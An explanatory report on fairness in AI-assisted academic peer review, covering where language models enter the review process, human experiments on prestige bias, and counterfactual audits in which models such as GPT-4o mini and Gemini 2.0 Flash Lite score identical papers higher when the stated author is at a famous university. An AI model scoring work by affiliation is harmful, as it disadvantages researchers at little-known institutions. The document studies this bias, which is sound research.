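# Fairness in automated academic peer review and the advantage of prestigious institutions

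## How peer review works and where AI is used in it

In peer review, researchers judge other researchers' papers before a journal or conference publishes them. Journals began to consult outside experts in the nineteenth century, but the practice became common only in the middle of the twentieth, and *Nature* made it formal in 1967. In most fields, journals organize peer review. In computer science, conferences also review full papers rather than just abstracts, and acceptance at a leading conference can count for more than a journal article.

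Since about 2023, people have used language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, in almost every step of this process. Their use has revived an old complaint that human reviewers favor papers from famous universities and rich company laboratories over those from little-known institutions. Language models could increase or reduce that advantage, depending largely on the step in which they are used and whether they are given the authors' names.

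### From submission to decision

Authors upload a paper to a submission system with their names, affiliations and some keywords. An editor, or one of the chairs at a conference, then decides whether to send it to reviewers. Rejection at this stage is called desk rejection. The reason can be clerical, such as the wrong template, or a judgement that the paper falls outside the venue's scope or adds too little. World Bank researchers who compared economics journals in 2017 found that editors desk-rejected between 21% and 66% of manuscripts, depending on the journal. The rate is far lower at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest in machine learning. In a retrospective on its 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) reported 779 desk rejections against 19,525 valid submissions.

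A paper that passes initial screening goes to reviewers. A journal editor typically chooses up to three by hand. At a large conference, software compares the paper with each reviewer's expertise and rules out people with a conflict of interest, such as recent co-authors. Each reviewer writes a report, usually with a score. The authors then reply, sometimes with a revised manuscript, and reviewers may change their minds. Reviewers only advise, and the journal's editor or the conference's chairs make the decision. Conference chairs act on the recommendation of an area chair, a senior researcher who weighs the paper's reviews.

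Luck plays a large part in the result of peer review. NeurIPS, another big machine learning conference, sent a sample of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees, and the outcome depended heavily on which reviewers a paper got, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026).

In single-blind review, the reviewers know who the authors are, but the authors don't know who the reviewers are. In double-blind review, neither group knows who the other is. These terms don't specify whether editors and chairs can see the names, which the submission system stores throughout.

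| Step | Who sees the author's name: single-blind | Who sees the author's name: double-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Desk screening | Editor or chair | Journal editor, usually; at conferences the top chairs, and area chairs at some |
| Reviewer assignment | Editor or chair; invited reviewers | Journal editor, usually; at conferences the software that checks for conflicts of interest |
| Reviews | Reviewers and editor | Not the reviewers |
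| Author reply | Reviewers and editor | Not the reviewers, provided the reply gives nothing away |
| Decision | Editor or chair | Journal editor, usually; area chairs at some conferences |

Double-blind review therefore protects an author mainly in the middle of the process, when reviewers assess the manuscript. At a journal whose editor desk-rejects two manuscripts in three, most rejections come from an editor who can see the authors' names. Anonymity rules vary between conferences. CHI 2026, the main conference on human-computer interaction, told authors to remove their names from the paper and the file's metadata, and worded its anonymity rule to cover external reviewers. ICLR's submission policies make authors' names public once reviewing ends, even on rejected papers.

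### The pressure behind adoption

Reviewers work unpaid, and there are now more papers than they can handle. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions to its 2026 conference, AAAI-26. That was about double the previous year's number, and the association tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people to cope, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). Tripling the committee in a year meant adding many people who had never reviewed for the conference before.

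Submissions have grown similarly at other venues. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and those to CHI from 3,182 to 6,730. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* (2026) lists 19,814 submissions to ICLR in 2026, up from 11,672 the year before. (The official total is slightly lower because it leaves out papers that broke the format rules.) According to a count that the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) shared in a social media post, ICLR 2027 drew about 60,000 papers in autumn 2026, more than all the conference's earlier years combined. Hiemstra called the idea of using AI reviewers to handle this growth "completely insane" and proposed conferences of invited speakers instead, partly because organisers could then make room for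 researchers from low-income countries.

The chairs of ICLR attribute the shortage of expert reviewers to the field's fast growth, which has left it with many more newcomers than experts. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author qualified to review for the conference. AI has also made it easy to produce what the chairs call "paper-shaped objects", texts that look like research to someone who cannot check their claims. The 18,054 reviewers of ICLR 2026 wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each, before the latest tripling.

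### Where AI comes in

Software has checked manuscripts for plagiarism at the screening stage since the 2010s, and language models are now taking on more of the work. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that ICLR 2026 used them to screen papers before review. It adds that conferences rarely disclose such automation, so nobody can say how common it is. CHI has been more open than most. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists a completeness check, a matching tool and a tool that flags candidates for desk rejection, and promises that a person will make every consequential decision. The completeness check has to handle author identities because, among other things, it verifies that authors who have pledged to review hold valid ORCIDs, the standard identifiers for researchers.

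The CHI software then matches the paper with reviewers. It compares descriptors of the paper with reviewers' registered expertise and suggests three candidates, whom the area chair may accept or replace, according to CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process*. CHI 2027's *Finding the Right Reviewers* (2026) notes that a computational model and an autoethnography can both be CHI papers. They need quite different reviewers, which makes matching hard. A bad match may also affect fairness, since a reviewer who cannot judge a method has more reason to rely on whatever else is visible, including a familiar name.

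Reviewers' private use of chatbots is the best-measured use of AI in peer review. In 2026 ICML banned language models for some reviewers and let others use them to understand papers and polish their own text. Kim and colleagues then surveyed 1,486 reviewers and chairs anonymously. In the survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban and 91.5% of those with permission said they had used a language model. Most of this use was for polishing text or understanding the paper. But 36.5% of the reviewers with permission also reported at least one use that broke the rules by delegating judgement to the model, such as asking it for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. These are the uses through which any bias in the model could affect a paper's score.

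Surveys of this kind probably underestimate AI use, because people under-report their own rule-breaking. ICML had also excluded the reviewers it caught breaking the ban. When Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial classifier of AI text, it labelled as human-written only 52.2% of reviews for papers under the ban and 37.0% of those for papers under the looser policy. The classifier overestimates AI use, because it can label a person's own review as machine text if a language model has tidied the prose. Actual AI use under the ban plausibly lies between the survey and classifier estimates.

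Pangram's makers scanned 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, classed 21% as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half, according to daily.dev's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*, a summary of a *Nature* report. These figures come from a company that sells detectors, though they do not look out of line with the ICML results.

Evidence from journals is more limited. In IOP Publishing's *AI and peer review 2025*, a survey by a physics publisher, 32% of respondents had used generative AI as reviewers, and Verma cites another survey in which more than half of researchers had. Kamila Markram, chief executive of the publisher Frontiers, says in NextShark's *Half of peer reviewers now use AI* that reviewers often keep to "surface tasks, like polishing language". *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) finds that AI text became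 more common in reviews at *Nature Communications* between 2022 and 2025. Its authors expect their method to miss many reviews in which a model only worded a person's ideas. Despite the limited data, AI use at journals matters for fairness because many journals are single-blind, and a reviewer who uploads a single-blind manuscript to a chatbot also uploads the title page, with the authors' names and institutions.

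Some venues use AI on the reviews themselves. In a 2025 study of more than 20,000 reviews, ICLR offered reviewers automated comments on their drafts, and 27% of those who received comments made changes. In May 2026, ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main computational linguistics conferences, offered a more limited tool. Reviewers could paste in the part of a draft that lists a paper's weaknesses and get suggestions, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle*. The tool proposes no scores and has no part in the decision.

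An official AI review goes much further. Here, an AI review is a complete review written by a language model, while an AI-assisted review is written by a person who used a model for part of it. The AAAI-26 pilot, described in Biswas's *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, call it the largest deployment to date. Official AI reviews remain rare, and 56% of the ICLR 2025 reviewers who were surveyed did not support them.

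The least documented use of AI is in writing reports and summaries for the people who decide on papers. CHI had planned a report for area chairs that would have assessed each new submission for originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity, but in August 2026 Cox and colleagues marked it as not in use for the 2027 conference. Area chairs can also use a chatbot themselves, and some at ICML did. Each area chair at CHI handles about fifteen papers, which makes a digest of the reviews tempting.

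Authors also use AI before peer review begins. ICLR 2027 gave them free automated feedback from a Google tool. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) states that reviewers and area chairs never see this feedback.

### Prestige and cumulative advantage

Institutional prestige is how highly other researchers regard a university or laboratory. Researchers who study its effects usually measure it by position in a published ranking, such as QS or Times Higher Education. They might count the top fifty universities as prestigious and compare them with universities ranked several hundred places lower.

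University rankings are a serviceable but crude measure of prestige. They score whole universities, while reviewers in a field think of particular groups and departments. They also leave out companies such as Google, whose name on a machine learning paper may impress a reviewer more than most universities' names would. The measure is also somewhat circular, because the Shanghai ranking gives universities credit for papers in *Nature* and *Science*, so a high place in it partly reflects earlier decisions by editors.

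In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of how scientific reputation reinforces itself. Drawing on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, he argued that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for work of similar quality, and that other scientists notice their papers sooner. He saw the same pattern in institutions. Centres with a record of excellence attract more money, their money and reputation attract the most promising students, and those students help produce the next results. The effect is named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. It is also called cumulative advantage, because early recognition brings resources that make further recognition more likely. Once it starts, the process can continue without anyone acting unfairly, since a committee that hires strictly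 on publication records will still pass on any bias in those records.

The ICLR chairs say that the impact of research often takes years to show, so institutions rely on publication as an early signal when they award jobs, tenure, grants and computing time. Researchers in under-resourced regions, where funding, equipment and library access are much scarcer, have fewer other signals to offer.

One close review decision can affect a researcher's funding for years. In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt found that applicants for Dutch research grants who landed just above the funding line collected more than twice as much money over the next eight years as those just below it, although the two groups' review scores were nearly identical. A rejected paper presumably does less harm than a lost grant, since its authors can submit it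 elsewhere. But researchers submit papers far more often than grant applications, and even the delay after a rejection can hurt someone on a short contract.

### Equal papers and unequal treatment

One question is whether AI gives the same work a lower score when it comes from a little-known institution. Acceptance rates cannot settle this. At ICLR 2026, desk rejection removed a quarter of the papers with no author qualified to review, and the rest still got in at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. That gap could come from weaker papers, harsher judgement or both. Rich laboratories can run more experiments and pay for more help, which makes some of their papers better. To show unequal treatment, a researcher has to keep the paper the same and change only the author, or find another way to compare papers of similar quality.

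The other question is whether AI favours famous institutions more or less than people do. King and Worthington list bias over author characteristics among the known faults of human review, and bias towards famous institutions among the worries about AI, which may have learned it from human texts. The CHI chairs defend their tools by arguing that the alternative to an imperfect AI-assisted process is an imperfect human one. They are right, but the human baseline varies between venues. A model with a mild bias towards famous universities might be fairer than the reviewers of a single-blind journal, who see the authors' names. The same model would make review less fair at a double-blind conference, where reviewers do not see the names, if the software passed the names to it.

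## How human reviewers respond to an author's institution

Reviewers who can see that a paper comes from a famous university or company tend to rate it more highly than reviewers who can't. Estimates of the difference vary widely, and several trials, mostly at medical journals, found none.

In a famous early experiment, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took twelve papers that psychology journals had already published, replaced the authors with invented ones at institutions such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research", and resubmitted the papers to the same journals. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) recount in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* that only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine papers went through full review and eight were rejected, often because reviewers saw serious flaws in the methods. The result is hard to interpret because Peters and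 Ceci had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under the original names. Some of those would probably have been rejected too, since acceptance depends so much on which reviewers a paper gets.

### Experiments that hid the names at random

Between 1987 and 1989, the economist Rebecca Blank ran an experiment at the *American Economic Review* in which 1,498 papers were randomly assigned to single-blind or double-blind review. According to Tomkins and colleagues, authors at the top and bottom institutions did about equally well under both systems. Authors at mid-ranking institutions, foreign authors and authors outside universities did better under single-blind review, when reviewers could see their names. Reviewers who simply rewarded prestige would not produce this pattern. One guess is that papers from the best departments were strong enough to do well whether or not reviewers knew who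 wrote them.

Tomkins and colleagues ran their own experiment at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. They split the reviewers at random into two groups and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers who could see the authors and affiliations and two who could not. They treated the blind reviewers' scores as an estimate of a paper's quality, then asked whether anything besides quality affected the other reviewers' recommendations. In simplified form, their model was

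$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 q + \beta_2 w$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a reviewer who sees the names recommends acceptance, $q$ is the blind reviewers' average score, and $w$ is 1 for a paper from a top-50 university and 0 otherwise. If reviewers ignored the university's name, $\beta_2$ would be zero. The estimate was 0.46, which multiplies the odds of a recommendation to accept by 1.58. A paper with a 30% chance of that recommendation would have about a 40% chance if it came from a top-50 university. The multiplier was 1.63 for papers by famous authors and 2.10 for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. American papers showed no sign of an advantage, and reviewers did not clearly favour papers from their own country.

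Seeing authors' names also affected reviewers' choices before they had read a paper. When WSDM reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to review, those who could see the names bid for about a fifth fewer papers than those who could not, and slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies.

The WSDM estimates may be too high. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, point out that two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.37, so their average score is a poor measure of quality. If top universities submit better papers, a reviewer who sees the names but ignores them will still prefer those papers. The blind scores capture only part of that difference in quality, so the model will attribute the rest to the university's name. In simulations without any bias, Stelmakh and colleagues found that the test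 could report bias half the time or more, instead of the intended maximum of 5%. They do not claim that the WSDM reviewers were unbiased. The conference organizers found the experiment convincing enough to switch to double-blind review in 2018.

Disagreement between reviewers makes all such effects hard to measure. Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, had 530 conference submissions reviewed both single-blind and double-blind, and found that only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same. Single-blind reviewers did favour papers with more senior co-authors, but much of the difference between the two lists was noise. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that double-blind review reduced prestige bias disappointingly little, and that reviewers disagreed more when they could not see authors' names. Reviewers who share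 a liking for famous authors will agree more often without being more accurate, so this extra disagreement need not count against hiding names.

### Personal fame and institutional prestige

Researchers can avoid estimating a manuscript's quality by sending the same manuscript to many reviewers and varying the names on it. Kanu Okike and colleagues did this in 2016 with an invented study of communication in the operating room. An orthopaedics journal helped them send it to 256 reviewers, and 119 completed a review. Some reviewers saw no names, while others saw the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Henry reports in *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige* that reviewers who saw the names were significantly more favourable, even though the manuscript contained five subtle mistakes. Both past presidents also came from prestigious institutions, so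 the experiment cannot separate the effect of their own reputations from that of their institutions.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) separated an author's prominence from their institution. It used a finance paper written by two of the study's own authors, both at Chapman University: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. The editor of a finance journal invited more than 3,300 people to review the paper and received 534 reports. The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author, so the name could not affect who agreed to review. These reviewers then received a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

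| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Little-known researcher | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These differences are very large for an identical text. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although they could have checked this in the paper itself. But the experiment used only one paper and an extreme contrast in personal fame, and it can't be used to estimate the effect of affiliation because both men had the same employer. A reviewer who only notices a well-known university on the title page should react much less strongly.

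In ordinary single-blind review, the invitation also names the author, which affects who agrees to review the paper. When the invitation named Smith, 38.5% of those who replied agreed to review, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua. Those who agreed to review a paper by an unknown author were more lenient, which offset part of the penalty. After accounting for this effect, Huber and colleagues found that Inoua's results were no longer significantly worse than those of the anonymous paper, while Smith's advantage remained.

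### Country and language

The largest randomized trial at a journal found a similar one-sided pattern for countries. From September 2019, *Functional Ecology* randomly assigned submissions to single-blind or double-blind review for three years. Fox counts about 3,700 reviewed papers in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias* (2023). STM Publishing's description of the trial plan listed university prestige among the traits to examine, but the main results, in *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (Fox, Meyer and Aimé, 2023), concern gender and location instead. Fox, Meyer and Aimé grouped countries by average English proficiency and by the human development index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

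Papers from highly developed countries got higher scores, and more invitations to revise, when reviewers knew who wrote them. Papers from less developed countries did about equally well either way. When the names were hidden, the two groups had similar results. The pattern was the same for English proficiency, but hiding the names did not change the gap between men and women. Fox describes the country effect as helping rich countries without harming poorer ones. That is true of the scores, but when a journal has limited space, accepting more papers from rich countries leaves less room for papers from elsewhere.

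Anonymity had this effect even though it often failed. About 60% of reviewers in the double-blind group said that they knew or suspected who the authors were, and about nine in ten of their guesses were at least partly right. They recognized authors by their study site, species, methods or references. (Software can identify authors from such clues as well.)

Hilda Bastian reanalysed some of the trial's data for PLOS Blogs' *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review* and is less confident in the result. The trial's three authors were all editors of the journal that published it, and Bastian could find no analysis plan written in advance. They counted both an invitation to revise and a rejection that allowed a new version to be submitted as a success. If only invitations to revise count, one of the differences linked to country is no longer statistically significant.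 They also did not follow papers through to publication.

Editors may bring back some of the bias that double-blind review removes. Bastian found that, regardless of trial group, editors at *Functional Ecology* sent papers from highly developed and English-speaking countries to reviewers more often. In *Editors Are Biased Too*, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same trial and found that, among papers that scored highly in review, editors tended to invite revisions more often when the first author was a man from a very highly developed country.

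Bastian lists ten randomized trials of hiding authors' names from journal reviewers, including those of Okike, Huber and Fox, and most found no effect. The three largest before the *Functional Ecology* trial were all at prominent medical journals, and they reported either no effect or a small one among reviewers who had not guessed the names. These trials are weak evidence that medical reviewers ignore prestige, because some were designed to measure the quality of reviews, and an unchanged rejection rate could hide a gain for one group of authors and an equal loss for another. *The present and future of peer review* also cites a contrary result from medical conference abstracts, where single-blind reviewers favoured prestigious institutions in the United States and other English-speaking countries.

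The country a study comes from can also affect readers' ratings of its relevance more than their ratings of its evidence. In an experiment by Harris, described in *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, participants rated abstracts from a high-income or low-income country on a 100-point scale. They rated the evidence from high-income countries only 1.35 points stronger, a difference that could be due to chance, but they rated the research 4.5 points more relevant.

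### Borderline papers at ICLR

Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, looked for prestige effects at ICLR without controlling which reviewers saw the names, as all of these experiments had done. ICLR is double-blind but publishes rejected papers' reviews and author names after the decisions. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers found the score at which a paper was equally likely to be accepted or rejected, and kept the papers within half a standard deviation of it. This left 10,416 borderline papers, for which the area chair's judgement mattered most.

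They compared papers with at least one author at a top-25 computer science institution to papers with none. The prestige results cover only 2021 onwards, because the records for earlier years lack affiliations. They counted company laboratories as outside the top 25, so a paper written entirely at Google fell into the less prestigious group. If area chairs favour such companies, as the WSDM reviewers seemed to, this choice makes the measured gap too small.

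In 2021, area chairs accepted 55.7% of borderline papers with an author from a top-25 institution and 45.2% of the others. Scores explain part of this gap, because a borderline paper's chance of acceptance rose from about 12% at the lowest scores to 86% at the highest. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore compared papers with equal scores, adjusting for field, length and year, separately in two halves of the data. Area chairs accepted papers without a top-25 author 0.5 percentage points less often in one half and 1.6 points less often in the other. Reviewers' scores showed no reliable gap, so the difference seems to arise when area chairs make their decisions.

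A gap this small could be due to chance. To check, Ibrahim and colleagues shuffled the prestige labels among each year's papers 9,999 times and counted how often the shuffled labels produced a gap as large as the observed one. For 2021 to 2025, this happened too often to rule out chance. They then repeated the analysis on 5,486 borderline papers from ICLR 2026, a year they had not looked at when they settled on their method. The gap there was 2.8 points, and shuffled labels rarely produced one as large, which is the best evidence that the gap is real.

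The gap was concentrated in papers whose authors an area chair could have identified. ICLR lets authors post a preprint, a public version with their names on it, before the decision. Among borderline papers with equal scores, those without a top-25 author had a disadvantage of 3.4 points if there was a preprint and 0.2 points if there wasn't. An area chair could have known who the authors were without breaking any rule, since people in a field often come across a preprint before they see the same paper as a submission.

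However, preprints may not be the cause. Authors choose which papers to post, and if famous laboratories post only their best work while others post everything, preprinted papers from the two groups would differ in ways not reflected in their scores. The existence of a preprint also doesn't show that the area chair saw it. Still, the 0.2-point figure suggests that human decisions at ICLR depend very little on prestige when names are hidden, so an AI tool would have little human bias to correct there.

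The country results at ICLR are weaker. Among papers with equal scores, area chairs accepted those from outside the rich Western democracies slightly more often from 2019 to 2025. In 2026 they accepted them 1.5 percentage points less often, which could be chance. These papers did have a disadvantage of 2.6 percentage points if there was a preprint, and an advantage of 1.8 points if there was not.

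### Testing for a higher bar

A higher acceptance rate for prestigious institutions at equal scores does not prove bias, because an area chair knows more about a paper than its average score. One reviewer may have misread the paper, or the authors may have answered the main objection well. If authors at rich laboratories write better replies, perhaps because they can run another experiment within a week, a fair area chair would accept more of their papers at the same score.

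The outcome test uses what happens to papers later. Suppose an area chair rates papers out of 100 and accepts those from top-25 institutions at 60, but requires 65 from everyone else. Among papers that were only just accepted, those from other institutions will be better on average because they had to reach 65. Rejected papers from other institutions will also be better on average, because they include papers rated between 60 and 65 that would have been accepted from a top-25 institution. If the area chair's ratings are reasonably accurate, both differences should show up in later citations.

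The test can mislead when accepted papers from one group exceed the acceptance bar by much more than those from the other. Suppose the bar is 60 for everyone, but top institutions submit many papers worth 90 while most accepted papers from elsewhere are worth 62. The accepted papers from top institutions will then do better on average, which looks as though they had faced a higher bar. Statisticians call this the infra-marginality problem. Ibrahim and colleagues reduced it by using only borderline papers. They also adopted a rule from the statisticians Johann Gaebler and Sharad Goel, under which researchers infer discrimination only if the group with the lower acceptance rate also has the better outcomes.

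For accepted papers, the researchers measured citations, how far a paper displaced earlier work, and novelty in two ways. For rejected papers, they also measured the standing of the venue that eventually published the work. They ran 27 tests comparing papers by their authors' institution, country and gender. None showed a higher bar for a group whose papers area chairs had also accepted less often.

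For institutions, the statistically reliable differences were in the opposite direction. Accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution later received 0.07 standard deviations fewer citations than equally scored papers with one, and rejected papers without one also received fewer. Accepted papers from outside the rich Western democracies received slightly more citations than others. Area chairs had not accepted papers from outside those democracies less often at equal scores, although the citation difference alone would suggest a higher bar.

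The test could still have missed a higher bar for little-known institutions, because prestige attracts citations as well as good reviews. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for how often the authors had been cited before, but a paper from a famous university can gain readers in other ways. If the extra citations outweigh the difference in quality that the higher bar creates, the test will not detect that bar. The researchers also could not trace about 30% of the rejected papers to a later version. Depending on what happened to those papers, the rejected work from little-known institutions could have been better or worse than the rest.

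### Prestige as information and as prejudice

An area chair can favour famous institutions without holding the others to a higher standard. Review scores are noisy, so a chair who wants to accept the best papers has a reason to use any other clue to their quality, and the authors' institution may be one. Economists call this statistical discrimination, as opposed to discrimination that comes from dislike of a group.

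If papers with the same score usually turn out slightly better when they come from a top-25 institution, an area chair who recognizes the authors might estimate the quality of one such paper at 61 and that of a paper with the same score from elsewhere at 59. With a bar of 60 for everyone, the chair would accept only the first. If these estimates are accurate on average, papers that barely get in will be equally good whichever group they come from, and the outcome test will find no difference. If the chair exaggerates the difference and puts the second paper at 55, papers from other institutions will have to be better to get in. The test can then detect the bias, at least when the outcome measures are fair.

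Ibrahim and colleagues think area chairs may be using prestige as this kind of clue. This would explain why the gap appears mainly where a preprint reveals the authors, and why the outcome tests showed no higher standard. The researchers cannot show that any area chair recognized an author, or that such guesses would be accurate.

*Understanding Bias in Peer Review* (Tomkins and Heavlin, 2017) reports the argument of single-blind review's supporters that knowing who the authors are helps a reviewer put the work in perspective. The American Economic Association, which publishes the journal that Blank studied, announced in 2011 that it would end double-blind review. It said that anonymity was hard to maintain and deprived reviewers of information, for example about conflicts of interest.

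A conference that chooses double-blind review has decided that reviewers should not use names to guess a paper's quality, whether the guess is accurate or prejudiced. The rule protects the author of a strong paper at a little-known institution, who would otherwise be judged by the average quality of other people's work there. Guesses based on prestige can also help keep themselves accurate, because they give famous institutions extra publications, which add to those institutions' cumulative advantage.

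## Experiments that change only the author on the same paper

A language model can review the same paper thousands of times with no memory of its earlier reviews, so researchers can submit one manuscript under many author names and compare the scores. This is hard to do with human reviewers. Huber and colleagues had to invite thousands of them to run such a test on a single finance paper.

In most of these experiments, models scored a paper somewhat higher when its stated author worked at a famous university or had a strong reputation. The difference was often small, and a few models showed almost none.

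### How a counterfactual audit works

Researchers call this kind of test a counterfactual audit. It comes from hiring research, where economists sent employers CVs under different names and counted the replies. An employer who received the same CV twice would notice, so the economists needed many different CVs. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, point out that a model keeps no memory between sessions, so an auditor can give it the same paper every time.

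The auditor removes the real authors' names, adds a line with an invented author and a university, and asks the model for a score. The auditor then repeats the request with another university in the same line. For a paper $p$, the affiliation effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid p, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid p, a_0]$$

Here $r$ is the score, $a_1$ is the prestigious university and $a_0$ is the other one. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over repeated requests, since many models give varying answers to the same question. Both versions contain the same text, so a difference in quality cannot explain the gap.

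Auditors usually include an anonymous version to see whether a gap comes from a bonus for famous universities or a penalty for the others. But naming any author at all may change a model's review. In the audit by Howell and colleagues, GPT-4o mini recommended rejecting 8.2% of the anonymous copies and 6.7% of all copies, nearly all of which named someone. If most named authors do better than anonymous ones, comparing a famous author's copy with an anonymous one will exaggerate the famous author's advantage over a little-known author.

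An audit measures the effect of revealing the author's name to a model, as happens when a reviewer for a single-blind journal uploads the title page. It cannot show how often models see the name, and it leaves out every advantage in the text itself, such as fluent English or extra experiments.

### Famous and little-known universities

von Wedel, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Affiliation Bias in Peer Review of Abstracts by a Large Language Model*, carried out an early test with medical abstracts and ChatGPT. Later researchers gave models whole papers. They include Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Justice in Judgment*, who cite the medical study as evidence that affiliation effects can be detected even when they are small.

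Macharla Vasu and colleagues took 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, six accepted and six rejected from each of 21 sub-fields. They asked nine models, mostly small ones from 2024 and early 2025, to rate each paper from 1 to 10. Each copy of a paper listed one author, from one of sixteen institutions. The eight stronger institutions were MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Cambridge, ETH Zurich, TU Munich, Peking, Tsinghua and a Max Planck institute. The eight weaker were Savannah State and Texas A&M–Kingsville in the United States, Rostock in Germany, Henan in China, Dong A in Vietnam, Midlands State in Zimbabwe, Gondar in Ethiopia and Lagos in Nigeria.

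Each institution appeared once with a man's name and once with a woman's, both typical of its country. One copy of a paper might list Olivia Johnson at MIT as its author, and another Tatenda Moyo at Midlands State. Each paper had sixteen author lines from stronger institutions and sixteen from weaker ones, and pairing every stronger line with every weaker one gave 256 comparisons. The table shows the results for papers that ICLR had rejected.

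| Model | Stronger institution scored higher | Weaker institution scored higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 26.9% | 7.6% | 65.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 21.9% | 9.7% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.6% | 6.9% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 15.3% | 10.4% | 74.3% |
| Mistral Small | 14.3% | 4.4% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 14.0% | 10.7% | 75.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 5.8% | 1.8% | 92.4% |
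| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9% | 2.8% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0% | 0.9% | 95.1% |

Most comparisons ended in a tie, but when the scores differed, every model favoured the stronger institution more often. The results for accepted papers were similar, with slightly smaller gaps in most models. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also list much higher win rates in a significance test, up to 94.2% for GPT-4o mini. Those rates appear to leave out ties, which would make them higher than the share of all papers that gain from a famous affiliation.

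To test whether higher scores would change decisions, Macharla Vasu and colleagues set an acceptance threshold for four of the models, based on ICLR 2025's acceptance rate of 31.7%. They then compared the decisions on the same papers with and without an author.

| Model | Rejected paper becomes accepted: stronger / weaker institution | Accepted paper becomes rejected: stronger / weaker institution |
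|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 16.7% / 10.3% | 10.3% / 17.5% |
| QwQ 32B | 21.4% / 17.5% | 3.2% / 7.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 6.3% / 3.2% | 17.5% / 23.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 7.1% / 4.8% | 19.0% / 23.0% |

Many of these changes are unrelated to prestige. The smaller DeepSeek model turned 19% of acceptances into rejections when it saw a *stronger* institution, so adding any author line must have changed its scores. The effect of prestige is the difference between the two figures in each cell, which ranges from about 2 to 7 percentage points. If the percentages refer to the 126 accepted and 126 rejected papers in the sample, as they appear to, each difference amounts to three to nine papers. That is too few to estimate the effect precisely, although all eight differences favour the stronger institutions.

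Howell and colleagues looked for a narrower effect, within the United States. They paired each of two elite research universities with a less prestigious one in the same state, and combined the four universities with forty names chosen to suggest different genders and ethnic groups. GPT-4o mini assessed ten recent papers from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal. It read each combination of paper, name and university fifty times for each of five tasks: an editor's score and desk-rejection decision, and a reviewer's score, comments and recommendation. Including the anonymous copies, this produced 402,500 responses.

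The less prestigious universities lowered the editor's score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. On a scale of 1 to 100, the editor's scores averaged about 82 and the reviewer's about 72, so these are losses of roughly 0.8 and 0.4 points. The reviewer's rejection rate rose from 6.7% to 7.2%. The desk-rejection rate barely changed, but this was a poor test of desk rejection because the model desk-rejected none of the papers from the physical or social sciences.

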